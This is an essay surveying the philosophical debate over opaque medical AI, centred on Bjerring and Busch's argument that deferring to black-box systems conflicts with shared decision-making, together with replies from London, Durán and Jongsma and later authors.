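# Jens Christian Bjerring and the debate over explainable medical AI

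## The conflict between black-box medicine and patient-centred medicine

Some of the most accurate AI systems in medicine produce a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment recommendation without reasons that a doctor could pass on to a patient. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Jens Christian Bjerring is a professor of philosophy at Aarhus University in Denmark, where he held a research grant on algorithmic decision-making from 2021 to 2025. Jacob Busch is a philosopher at the same university.

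In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, published online in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2020, Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors who follow black-box AI systems cannot give patients what shared decision-making requires. They aim to show that black-box medicine conflicts with patient-centred medicine, but they do not try to resolve the conflict or call for a ban on the systems.

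### Why a neural network is a black box

A black-box system, in their sense, is an AI system where people can control the inputs and observe the outputs, but no one can explain why a given input leads to a given output. Black-box medicine is medical practice in which such systems play an essential role in decisions by aiding practitioners, not replacing them.

Bjerring and Busch contrast black-box AI with the expert system, an older kind of AI program. To build one, an engineer interviews specialists, watches how they reason, and writes down what they know as a store of facts about the field and an "inference engine". In simple cases, the inference engine is a long list of if-then rules for drawing conclusions from the facts. Anyone who wants to know why the program gave an answer can retrace which rules it applied and in what order. Specialists will find that trace informative because the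 rules copy inferences they already make.

A deep neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed, usually non-linear, function f to the sum. Its output, f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), becomes an input to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's final outputs with the desired ones over a large set of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Nobody writes medical rules into the network, and its hidden layers come to encode features of the data that no person selected.

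An engineer cannot explain a neural network's prediction by citing the principles behind its design, because the design contains no principles about disease. The formula for a single unit does not explain the prediction either, because it has the same form throughout the network, and only the weights determine whether a network detects skin cancer or something else. There may be millions of weights, and no human being can take in a function with that many parameters. Software might group the network's features into a smaller number, but the groups might not mean anything to a doctor. More training in computer science would not help the doctor, because the data scientists who built the network cannot explain its predictions either.

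### The argument

Doctors already defer to sources that know more than they do. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read a magnetic resonance image adopts the opinion of a specialist in such images, because the specialist knows more, errs less and predicts better. If an AI system outdoes the specialist on those same counts, Bjerring and Busch reason, it takes over the specialist's role. Their argument can be put in five steps:

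1. In some areas of medicine, black-box systems will be more accurate, more reliable and more knowledgeable than the best human practitioners.
2. A practitioner who knows of such a source ought, other things being equal, to bring her own verdict into line with it. This is her epistemic obligation.
3. No one can reconstruct why a black-box system reached its verdict, so a practitioner who adopts the verdict cannot give the patient the reasons for it.
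4. Shared decision-making requires the practitioner to give the patient those reasons, in a form the patient can understand and weigh.
5. So a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligation by following a black-box system fails the ideal of shared decision-making.

The qualification "other things being equal" leaves considerable room for exceptions. Bjerring and Busch suggest that a practitioner might be excused from following the system if medical judgement includes practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or if patients have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. They also say that practitioners in black-box medicine are not "bound to follow" the systems' recommendations. This is slightly at odds with an obligation to follow them, unless the obligation is a default that good reasons can defeat. On that reading, the conclusion is that a default duty conflicts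 with the ideal of patient-centred medicine, and it remains open which should give way. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that the conflict might be a reason to drop the duty.

Bjerring and Busch were making a forecast when they claimed that AI systems would be more accurate than doctors. They cited a network that recommended referrals for retinal disease with an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. They added that such gaps shrank considerably once clinicians could see the patient's history and notes as well as the scan. For the rest of the argument, they assumed that better systems would come.

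The forecast now looks largely right for diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which AI models act as a panel of doctors, asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases and 80.3% of 325 emergency department cases. Generalist physicians scored 36.1% and 46.8%. The cases were simulated from written records, and another AI system supplied the test results, so nobody examined a patient.

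Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), reported a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists working with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard practice of two radiologists reading each image, and false alarms were no more common. The trial tested AI as an aid to radiologists, the arrangement Bjerring and Busch have in mind, so it does not show how well the software would have performed alone.

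AI's ability to choose treatments is less settled. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE system before an urgent care appointment. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's practitioners in the quality of their lists of possible diagnoses, or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans, but the practitioners' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The practitioners had the advantage of reading AMIE's transcript and then meeting the patient, while AMIE ran on a 2025 model.

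Newer models have done better on treatment, at least in simulation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test using 150 invented primary care consultations in Polish. Physician reviewers rated the initial treatment plans of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 86.6 out of 100 and those of a group of eight physicians at 61.2. Most of the researchers work for a company whose own medical AI product scored slightly below Opus.

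### What patient-centred medicine asks for

Patient-centred medicine is the ideal that care should respect patients' values and treat them as equal partners who share information and deliberate with the practitioner. It developed in opposition to a view of patients as carriers of disease and doctors as people who gave orders. Bjerring and Busch cite studies that link it to better health outcomes, more satisfied patients, fewer readmissions and lower costs. They concede that healthcare often falls short of this ideal and that some patients do not want much part in decisions. They divide the ideal into two tenets and find that black-box medicine conflicts with only one of them.

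One tenet of patient-centred medicine is that patients are persons, whose values, beliefs and circumstances bear on their health. If a man dies of lung cancer caused by smoking, his depression and unemployment may explain why he smoked. Bjerring and Busch see no obvious conflict between this tenet and black-box medicine, even though an algorithm works on data and a person is more than a set of data points. As long as the system is an aid, doctor and patient can still talk about what the patient cares about. If a system designed to eradicate a disease recommends a treatment that clashes with the patient's values, they can look for another. Doing so departs from the epistemic obligation, but values are among the things that can override it.

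The conflict begins with the other tenet, equal partnership, which Bjerring and Busch describe with a formula from the physician Ronald Epstein and his colleagues: "shared information, shared deliberation, and shared mind". Doctor and patient should both understand what the symptoms are and how they bear on the diagnosis and the possible treatments, so that the patient can make an informed decision. Courtesy and a sheet of facts and figures are not enough. A doctor who lacks this understanding cannot share it with the patient.

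### The case of Mary

To illustrate the conflict, Bjerring and Busch imagine a deep neural network that estimates a patient's risk of a highly aggressive type of breast cancer. The network draws on millions of patient records and millions of research articles, uses hundreds of patient variables, and is far more accurate than any human expert. It has also found correlations that surprise the medical community. Researchers cannot explain these correlations or test them in a controlled experiment, and they can hardly speculate about a biological cause.

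Mary comes to the clinic. Her doctor examines her, asks some questions and enters her answers into the network, which estimates her risk at 92%. The doctor meets his epistemic obligation by adopting the estimate, and he tells her the result.

Mary may then ask, "why do I have such a big risk of developing breast cancer?" The doctor can say that the network is very reliable and that it has somehow compared her with a vast number of people like her. Bjerring and Busch doubt that most people would find this even minimally informative. They also doubt that a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces to account for the network's output, would help much if it consisted of 1,237 patient variables and their interlocking ranges.

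Software that gives patients this kind of number already exists. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised Clairity Breast, which analyses a screening mammogram and estimates the patient's percentage risk of breast cancer over the next five years, as AuntMinnie reported in *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*. Developers differ in how much opacity they accept. According to *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026), the developers of Mirai, a publicly available risk model, trained it "in a fully black-box manner", while the commercial Transpara models first identify clinically meaningful features in the mammogram and then combine them. Even with Mirai, which used only mammograms in that comparison, a doctor could tell Mary that her score came from something in the image, which is more than the doctor in the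 thought experiment can say.

In a second version of the case, the network also ranks treatments by their likelihood of success. It ranks treatment X, the surgical removal of both breasts, highest and gives chemotherapy (Y) and hormonal treatment (Z) low probabilities. The doctor can go through the side effects of each option with Mary, who strongly prefers Z. But he cannot tell her why Z scores so much worse than X.

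This version is harder for the doctor than the risk estimate, because Mary now has to make a choice that will alter her life. Before agreeing to surgery, she would want to know if Z scored badly because of a fact about her that was out of date or that she could change. She does know the odds and the side effects. The whole argument depends on whether these are enough for an informed choice, and Bjerring and Busch say only that Mary is "arguably" still missing a crucial element of understanding. They also consider an objection, taken from the philosopher Alex London, that doctors without AI often cannot explain their treatments either. They answer that the opacity of black-box systems is more radical.

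### Paternalism, evidence and the limits of the claim

Under the old paternalism, the patient obeyed a doctor who was better informed. Mary and her doctor both have excellent grounds to trust the network, but neither knows why it ranks surgery first. Bjerring and Busch suggest that black-box medicine brings back, in what they call a loose sense, a kind of epistemic paternalism, their term for withholding information that it would be in a person's interest to have. This new kind is odd because it affects the doctor as well as the patient, and nobody is withholding anything deliberately. They do not predict a return to paternalism across the board, since the patient's values still count. But a patient who knows that her doctor defers to the system may come to see the system as the expert.

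Bjerring and Busch deny that their argument shows a conflict between evidence-based medicine itself and patient-centred medicine. In evidence-based medicine, decisions should rest on the best available research, above all randomised trials and analyses that pool many studies, and a system that could take in all of this evidence seems ideally suited to that aim. But a standard definition of evidence-based medicine also includes the patient's values and concerns alongside research and clinical expertise, and requires doctors to work them into shared decisions. Black-box medicine therefore conflicts with evidence-based medicine too, and the severity of the conflict depends on how much weight one gives to shared decision-making.

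Mary's case is deliberately extreme, and Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that many medical AI systems will be far less opaque. Their general claim is that the more medicine turns into black-box medicine, the less of the patient-centred ideal it can keep. They leave aside systems that advise patients directly, without a practitioner, although they expect the conflict to grow as human involvement shrinks. The conflict may also be more acute in general practice and ordinary hospital care, where patients arguably make most of their informed decisions, than in highly specialised treatment.

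The argument does not apply to transparent systems. A doctor who used only those would face no immediate problem of opacity, but she might give up some accuracy, because the best-performing methods tended to be the least transparent when Bjerring and Busch wrote. They do not rule out that research on explainable AI will one day show doctors why a network makes its predictions, and they say their conclusions would then have to be adjusted.

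## The case for relying on accurate systems that nobody can explain

Long before AI, doctors prescribed treatments that nobody could explain. In a 2019 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, the philosopher Alex London used this fact to defend black-box systems. If he is right, the conflict that Bjerring and Busch describe is much less new than it looks, and they answer him in a section of their paper.

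### London's argument from ordinary medicine

London thinks people expect experts to explain themselves partly because some experts can. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs an arch of a certain shape because engineers understand the forces involved very well. Her explanation shows outsiders that the decision was not arbitrary and lets them hold her accountable for mistakes.

Medicine has much less causal knowledge to draw on. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and London notes that why it works remains uncertain. This is ordinary opacity, the lack of known mechanisms behind many drugs, tests and expert judgements in medicine without AI. It also affects decisions about individual patients, who often differ from the people in trials, so doctors have to judge how age,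 sex or another illness will change a drug's effect. These judgements come from what London calls "the neural network in the clinician's head", which colleagues often cannot inspect.

Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Trials showed they were wrong. Another false theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

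London concludes that careful testing protects patients better than a plausible explanation does. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for these harms.

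London applies the argument to a well-known example. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers who reported this preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about the risk under standard care, and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needed care. He would restrict each system to the exact task for which researchers have shown it to be accurate. He also wants each system tested on several data sets and in trials against standard care that measure outcomes patients care about before it reaches the clinic, and audited afterwards. These requirements are demanding, but someone still has to notice a pattern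 like the one with asthma before anyone can write the restriction, and inspecting a model is one way to notice it.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that aspirin and lithium are treatments, while a diagnostic system contributes to decisions. A doctor who does not know how lithium works can still say she chose it because it helped patients with similar symptoms, ideally as confirmed by trials. Buijsman also argues that London's own examples of failed theories show that doctors can do harm by deciding for the wrong reasons, so it helps to know the reasons. This is a fair criticism of the drug examples, but it does not answer London's remarks about clinical judgement, which do concern decisions, and Buijsman allows that people may value a doctor's track record more than her reasons.

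### Bjerring and Busch's reply

Bjerring and Busch begin with a doctor who uses a new blood test because it is more reliable than the old one, though she has no idea how it works. Some specialist or researcher could explain the test, they argue, but no one can explain a black-box system. This distinction holds for blood tests, but not for lithium, which no expert can fully explain, or for an experienced doctor's hunch that no colleague can reconstruct.

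They accept that experts cannot explain how some drugs work. But they answer that a doctor who prescribes such a drug can still share facts from its trials: the participants' age, sex and ethnicity, how researchers tested the drug, and the statistical results. With these facts she can answer some of the patient's "why" questions, or at least make a qualified guess. They say this kind of basic information may not be available for a black-box system.

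This comparison is uneven, because it sets the drug's trial beside the network's internal features. The trial's proper counterpart is the study that validated the system, and researchers can report who took part in that too. After the Swedish mammography trial, a doctor could tell a woman how many women took part and how many more cancers radiologists caught with AI support. Even Mary's imaginary network has a demonstrated record of accuracy, so somebody must have compared its estimates with what happened to patients. If trial statistics help a patient on lithium to deliberate, similar statistics about an AI system should be of some help too.

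Drug trials and validation studies still provide somewhat different kinds of information. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with people who did not. A validation study usually measures how often a system's outputs match the correct answer, and an accurate system may still make no difference to anyone's health. Researchers can test whether it does by running a randomised trial of the system in use. But trial facts about lithium describe the treatment that the patient is considering, while validation data describe the system that recommends it. A woman choosing between surgery and hormonal treatment can learn from validation data how often the system is right, but not why it ranks surgery higher for her. The reply to London is therefore strongest for treatment rankings, where the patient has to compare options.

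Validation data can also go out of date sooner for an algorithm than for a drug. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Patients' surroundings can change too. They imagine a system that rightly leans towards diagnosing severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, and the system may be sending people from that area for unnecessary surgery.

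Bjerring and Busch doubt that it would help for a doctor to tell the patient which features the network relies on, because these could be a jumble of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. London agrees that such information may be useless but draws the opposite conclusion. One model linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record to a higher chance of returning to hospital, but knowing this did not show what caused the return or how to prevent it. The jumble also supports Bjerring and Busch less than they need, because a doctor could name every item in it and the patient could check whether each was true of her. Neither would know why those items predict disease, but doctors also don't know why lithium works. Bjerring and Busch's point is stronger when nobody can put the features into words.

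Bjerring and Busch end by discussing patients' trust in their doctors. A doctor who recommends an unexplained drug can appeal to her authority, and the patient can accept her advice because he trusts her as a person. A doctor who follows a black-box system understands it no better than her patient does, as in Mary's case, so the patient may come to trust the machine instead of the doctor. They think this is risky because networks sometimes fail in ways that people rarely do, such as giving radically wrong answers on data from outside their training. They also describe a doctor who suspects that her patient will reject the system's advice. She can recommend a worse option that he will accept, or keep recommending the better one and lose his trust.

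How often this happens depends on how patients react, and Bjerring and Busch assume that explanations raise trust. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes a contrary opinion in its survey of the arguments, that "patients trust technology if their doctors recommend it". In that case, patients' trust in the technology would depend on their trust in their doctors. Too much trust is also a danger. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable decision-support systems are, and consider it an open empirical question whether black-box systems make it worse.

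### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer what London does not, a general theory of when a person is justified in believing an output that nobody can explain. Durán is a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, and Jongsma works at University Medical Center Utrecht. They cite neither London nor Bjerring and Busch, but their theory bears directly on that exchange.

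Durán and Jongsma distinguish opacity from a lack of transparency. An algorithm is opaque if no person or group can follow its computation. If someone stopped it halfway, nobody could explain its current state, reconstruct the earlier ones or predict the next. Transparency means making some of the inner workings visible, usually with a second algorithm. For a skin cancer classifier, the second algorithm might relate the size, shape and colour of a mole to the label "melanoma". This would make the classifier more transparent, but it would still be opaque because nobody could follow its computation. They add that someone would have to vouch for the second algorithm too, although Buijsman denies that this leads to an endless regress.

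They propose to leave opacity unsolved and work around it. Computational reliabilism is the view that belief in an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain its workings. It adapts process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On that theory, a child who counts two apples and two more is justified in believing that there are four, because counting small numbers is usually a reliable process. Durán first developed the idea for computer simulations, and he and Nico Formanek set it out in *Grounds for trust* (2019). Their formal version compares two probabilities:

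P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process produced the earlier results by luck)

Durán and Jongsma illustrate this with "dose-AI", an imaginary black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI is a reliable system, which gives trustworthy results most of the time. To establish that it is reliable, they look to four indicators:

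- verification and validation, in which developers compare outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or some accident of how people built it;
- the history of successes and failures in designing and running such algorithms;
- expert knowledge, including specialists' judgement of the system and its results.

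Durán and Jongsma would add transparency as a further indicator. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it. Véliz and colleagues noticed this tension in their response to the paper. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list the relation between reliabilism and transparency among the worries their commentators shared.

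A doctor who is justified in believing a prediction must still decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can believe the prediction. What they should do depends on how they weigh the risks, and often on the patient's values, so Durán and Jongsma want doctors never to follow a system's recommendations blindly and to discuss them with patients.

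Durán and Jongsma disagree with Bjerring and Busch about what that discussion should cover. They say that doctors must be able to explain what the recommended treatments would involve, but need not explain the algorithm. They think that a system threatens autonomy by offering the patient no choice, not by being opaque. Their solution is for the system to rank several suitable treatments, and for the system or the doctor to provide information about risks and side effects. But Mary had all of this, and Bjerring and Busch still thought that she lacked something she needed. Véliz and colleagues give a further reason to side with her. A ranking may hide judgements about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth, so neither the doctor nor the patient can question them.

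Reliabilism therefore does little to refute Bjerring and Busch. It concerns when a clinician may believe an output, and they already grant that Mary's doctor has excellent reasons to believe the output he receives. They are asking what he can tell her. Durán and Jongsma concede that what patients and professionals need for a conversation about treatment requires further reflection.

### Later versions and objections

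Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, connection to scientific knowledge and expertise, and scrutiny by the scientific community and others. High accuracy is a form of technical performance and is not enough by itself. He discusses a network that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. The network scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán denies that it was reliable, because its categories had no connection to research on crime. To illustrate scrutiny, he cites the arthritis drug baricitinib, which researchers used an AI system to identify as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could expose patients with weak immune systems to other viruses.

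This version is stricter than London's position. London trusts test results over theory, whereas Durán doubts that even accurate data analysis has scientific merit if it is unconnected to established knowledge and the relevant scientists have not assessed its outputs. By that standard, a doctor might not be justified in believing a network like Mary's, whose correlations nobody can connect to biology. The doctor would then have no epistemic obligation to follow it, and there would be no conflict with patient-centred medicine.

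Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, defends reliabilism against an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. For example, few hospitals would keep using a system that calculated 999 doses correctly and then recommended a fatal one, even though its success rate would be excellent.

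Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that assessing a system's reliability requires considering its users and the ethical stakes. They add that for reliabilism to guide action, the person acting needs her own justification, typically with institutions dividing up the work of checking. This brings reliabilism closer to Bjerring and Busch's concern, since a doctor can pass on only the reasons she has. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to teams of people and AI. It treats complementarity, roughly the team's advantage over either member alone, as another sign of reliability. This fits black-box medicine, where the system aids a doctor.

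### When overall accuracy hides a weak subgroup

A system can be accurate on the whole and poor for some patients. The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem.

| Group | Patients | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Minority | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 943 | 94.3% |

Minority patients are a tenth of the total, but they receive 30 of the system's 57 wrong diagnoses. Suppose that doctors working alone are right 90% of the time in both groups. The system makes more correct diagnoses overall, 943 to the doctors' 900, but among minority patients the doctors make 90 and the system makes 70. A doctor who always followed the source with the better overall record would harm her minority patients.

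A reliabilist can reply that the system was never reliable for the minority. Durán defines reliability over "an appropriate range of cases" and accepts that a system may be reliable in only one place. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded on the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local clinicians. By the same reasoning, a doctor may believe the imaginary system's diagnosis of a majority patient but should not rely on it for a minority patient. Researchers could discover this difference in reliability by testing each group separately, without explaining any of the outputs. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation similarly calls on developers to report results for clinically relevant subgroups and say where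 predictions are less reliable.

The reply works only if researchers know which groups to compare. Every patient belongs to many groups, defined by traits such as age, sex, ancestry and other illnesses, and each further division shrinks the samples. With 100 minority patients, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With 25, the margin would be about 18. Opacity makes it harder to find the right groups, because nobody can see which facts about a patient lead the system to make mistakes. Still, a doctor can tell a minority patient that the system is wrong for about three in ten people in the patient's group, and the two of them can decide how much to rely on it.

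### Validation and impact studies

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) takes a position close to London's. It argues that post-hoc explanations may give doctors little information relevant to a decision and can lead to misplaced trust. It holds that patients and clinicians should instead base their trust on rigorous validation, which checks whether a model's predictions are correct, and on impact studies, which examine what changes when people use the model. It adds to London's position by arguing that impact studies should assess the effect on shared decision-making.

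Researchers could test part of the dispute with Bjerring and Busch. They could give some patients an unexplained risk estimate, give others the usual consultation, and compare how well each group understood its options and whether people's choices fitted their values. If the patients with the unexplained estimate did just as well, Bjerring and Busch would find it harder to maintain that patients cannot make an informed choice without knowing the reasons for an estimate, though they could still say that patients are entitled to those reasons whether or not they improve the decision.

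## Objections and amendments to the patient-centred argument

Writers who cite Bjerring and Busch tend to treat their paper as a demand for explainable AI. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, place them among those who want explainability to play a larger role, and place London and Durán on the opposing side. This reading is a fair guess at where the argument leads, since anyone who takes the conflict seriously has a reason to want systems that doctors can explain. But Kempt and colleagues also link Bjerring and Busch to an "absolute explainability view", which holds that AI must be explainable "no matter what". Bjerring and Busch do not hold this view, since they leave open whether greater accuracy is worth the loss of an explanation.

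Justin Blackman and Richard Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 for their review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. They analysed 34 publications from a six-year period and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no movement towards one. Bjerring and Busch's paper is not among the 34. It fits best under autonomy and informed consent, one of the review's nine themes, which covers the dispute over whether patients must understand how a conclusion was reached or only the possible benefits and harms. Blackman and Veerapen think the benefits and harms are enough, provided a clinician makes the decision. They also say that many defenders of explainability confuse black-box systems with automated decisions. Bjerring and Busch avoid that mistake, because the systems they discuss only aid doctors.

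### The duty to defer

Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who knows of a more accurate source should, by default, adopt its conclusion. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that an AI output can never settle what to do, because a treatment decision also needs premises about what is good or bad for the particular patient. He imagines a patient, Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would end an activity she cares about, or because of her religion. Even an accurate prediction does not contain these premises, so the clinician has to add them.

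Holm treats Bjerring and Busch as allies. He cites them for the idea that clinicians may even be obligated to use a validated output in their reasoning, and he uses their breast cancer case to show that shared decision-making requires explanations. He allows that validation alone may sometimes justify a clinician in deferring to the output when shared decision-making is not at stake.

His argument narrows the duty to defer but does not remove it. The doctor should adopt the system's estimate of how likely each treatment is to succeed, but she has no duty to recommend the treatment it ranks first. Bjerring and Busch can accept this, since they already let a patient's values override the system. Mary's problem also remains, because the estimates are unexplained.

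Bjerring himself later helped to loosen the connection between accuracy and reliance. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, take up the debate about double standards, which concerns whether AI systems should meet a stricter or looser requirement than human decision-makers. Most of that debate has been about transparency. They turn to accuracy, which they calculate in the same way for people and machines:

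Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / (true positives + true negatives + false positives + false negatives)

Mainz and colleagues argue that it can be permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to rely on an AI system that is less accurate than the best clinician reasonably available. Accuracy here means the share of all yes-or-no predictions that are correct.

One reason is cost, since a cheaper system frees money for other care. They cite a study of diabetic screening in Singapore that projected savings of about $15 million a year by 2050 with no loss of accuracy, but add that the savings must produce a net medical benefit. Many people would also object to missing more stomach cancers to treat more broken ankles.

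The other reason is speed, which can matter more than accuracy when delay does great harm and unnecessary treatment does little. Their example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, in which each hour without treatment raises the risk of death by roughly 8%. They compare clinicians with a less accurate system that raises the alarm earlier. The figures in this comparison are invented, and some of those below follow from the others.

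| | Clinicians | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for 100 patients | 90 | 80 |
| False positives | 5 | 10 |
| False negatives | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths among patients detected too late | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths, if every missed patient dies | 15 | 10 |

Mainz and colleagues describe all 100 patients as developing sepsis, which would make false positives impossible. The example works if the 100 patients are being assessed and only some of them have sepsis.

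They cite Bjerring and Busch's paper but do not discuss its duty to defer, though their argument affects it. Clinicians with an accuracy of 0.9 have no epistemic obligation to defer to a system with an accuracy of 0.8, yet a hospital may have good reason to use it. Doctors could then end up acting on outputs they have no duty to believe, and their patients would be no better informed than Mary. So the conflict with patient-centred medicine can arise even when the AI is less accurate than the doctor.

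The sepsis case also suggests a way to reduce the conflict. A doctor can tell the patient that antibiotics are fairly safe, that waiting is dangerous and that the system often detects sepsis early. The patient can weigh these reasons for treatment without understanding the algorithm. The reasons are weaker if the treatment is riskier than Mainz and colleagues assume, as some doctors in Durán and Jongsma's example of the premature baby would say it is. A doctor cannot argue this way for removing both breasts, because unnecessary surgery would be a serious harm.

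### How much explanation a patient needs

Kempt and colleagues propose "relative explainability", judging AI against the explanations doctors actually give. Doctors often use rules of thumb because they lack the time to consider everything. Such a doctor can explain why she looked for certain evidence, but she cannot give a full derivation of the diagnosis. They argue that demanding one from an AI system would be a double standard.

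Kempt and colleagues still hold AI to a somewhat higher standard than doctors. A doctor chooses a heuristic and can abandon it, so she can take responsibility if it misleads her. They argue that she often cannot opt out of diagnostic AI, because the system produces the data from which her diagnosis starts. They think this difference justifies the higher standard, so it is not a double standard. Regulators would apply the higher standard when they certify a system, much as they certify drugs. In the clinic, doctors and patients would then need only enough information to assess risks and benefits, which Kempt and colleagues compare to a medicine's package insert.

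Mary already has the kind of information that a package insert contains. Kempt and colleagues say that patients can feel confident in a decision if they are satisfied with the information, and many patients would be. Mary is not satisfied, so their proposal does not help her.

Blackman and Veerapen instead compare unexplained AI outputs with diagnoses that doctors cannot explain. An idiopathic illness has no known cause, and doctors diagnose some diseases only by ruling out everything else. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. They find nothing in the literature on whether such patients can consent to treatment, which they take as a sign of a double standard against AI.

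For treatment recommendations, they pose a dilemma. If the clinician has other knowledge to draw on, she can explain her own reasoning to the patient. If she has none, she could not assess the system's explanation, so it would be useless to her. Neither case quite fits Mary's doctor. He knows a good deal about breast cancer, but he follows the network because it draws on more information than he has, so his own reasoning would not be the basis for the recommendation. And an explanation he could not fully assess might still help Mary, who could correct any outdated fact about her that it contained.

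In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (2024), Anne Gerdes of the University of Southern Denmark argues that researchers should test a system on past data and then in the clinic that will use it. She adds that doctors should also have a practical, incomplete explanation of its outputs. She applies this to the breast cancer case and concludes, more firmly than Bjerring and Busch did, that the patient cannot give informed consent without an explanation.

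Gerdes accepts less explanation when little is at stake. At Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg University Hospital in Denmark, a black-box algorithm scores knee images for osteoarthritis. Patients without the condition get an MRI scan straight away, and those with it have further consultations. If a patient asks why he is not having a scan, she thinks he needs to know only that the algorithm follows the Danish guidelines and that its performance is certified and monitored. The guidelines do not approve scans for knee osteoarthritis, so this answer already gives him a reason for the decision, even though how the algorithm recognises the condition remains opaque. The short explanation may therefore be enough as much because the rule is public as because the stakes are low.

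In *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare* (2025), Gerdes answers the objection that AI systems steer patients when they rank treatments. A patient with an unordered list would have to ask the doctor to compare the treatments pair by pair, and might be exhausted before considering what she herself wanted. With a ranked list, she could spend that effort on her values. This is a good reply to those who object to rankings as such, but it does not make the ranking less opaque.

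Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022), in *Three observations about justifying AI*, argue that patients are owed good reasons for a decision, but that these need not include how an algorithm works. They imagine a black-box system paired with a second algorithm that offers a medical justification for each output. Software that classifies bird images already does something similar, identifying a western grebe and citing its long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eyes. A doctor could judge whether the justification made sense and treat a bad one as a warning. They acknowledge that medical knowledge has gaps, so a doctor who rejected every output without a plausible justification would sometimes reject the best treatment.

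They give two reasons to want justifications even from a very accurate system. First, doctors do not learn from verdicts alone. Second, a doctor who understands a patient's condition can cope with the unexpected, whereas a system may become unreliable when circumstances change. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* similarly emphasises that clinicians are expected to justify their decisions as well as produce good outcomes.

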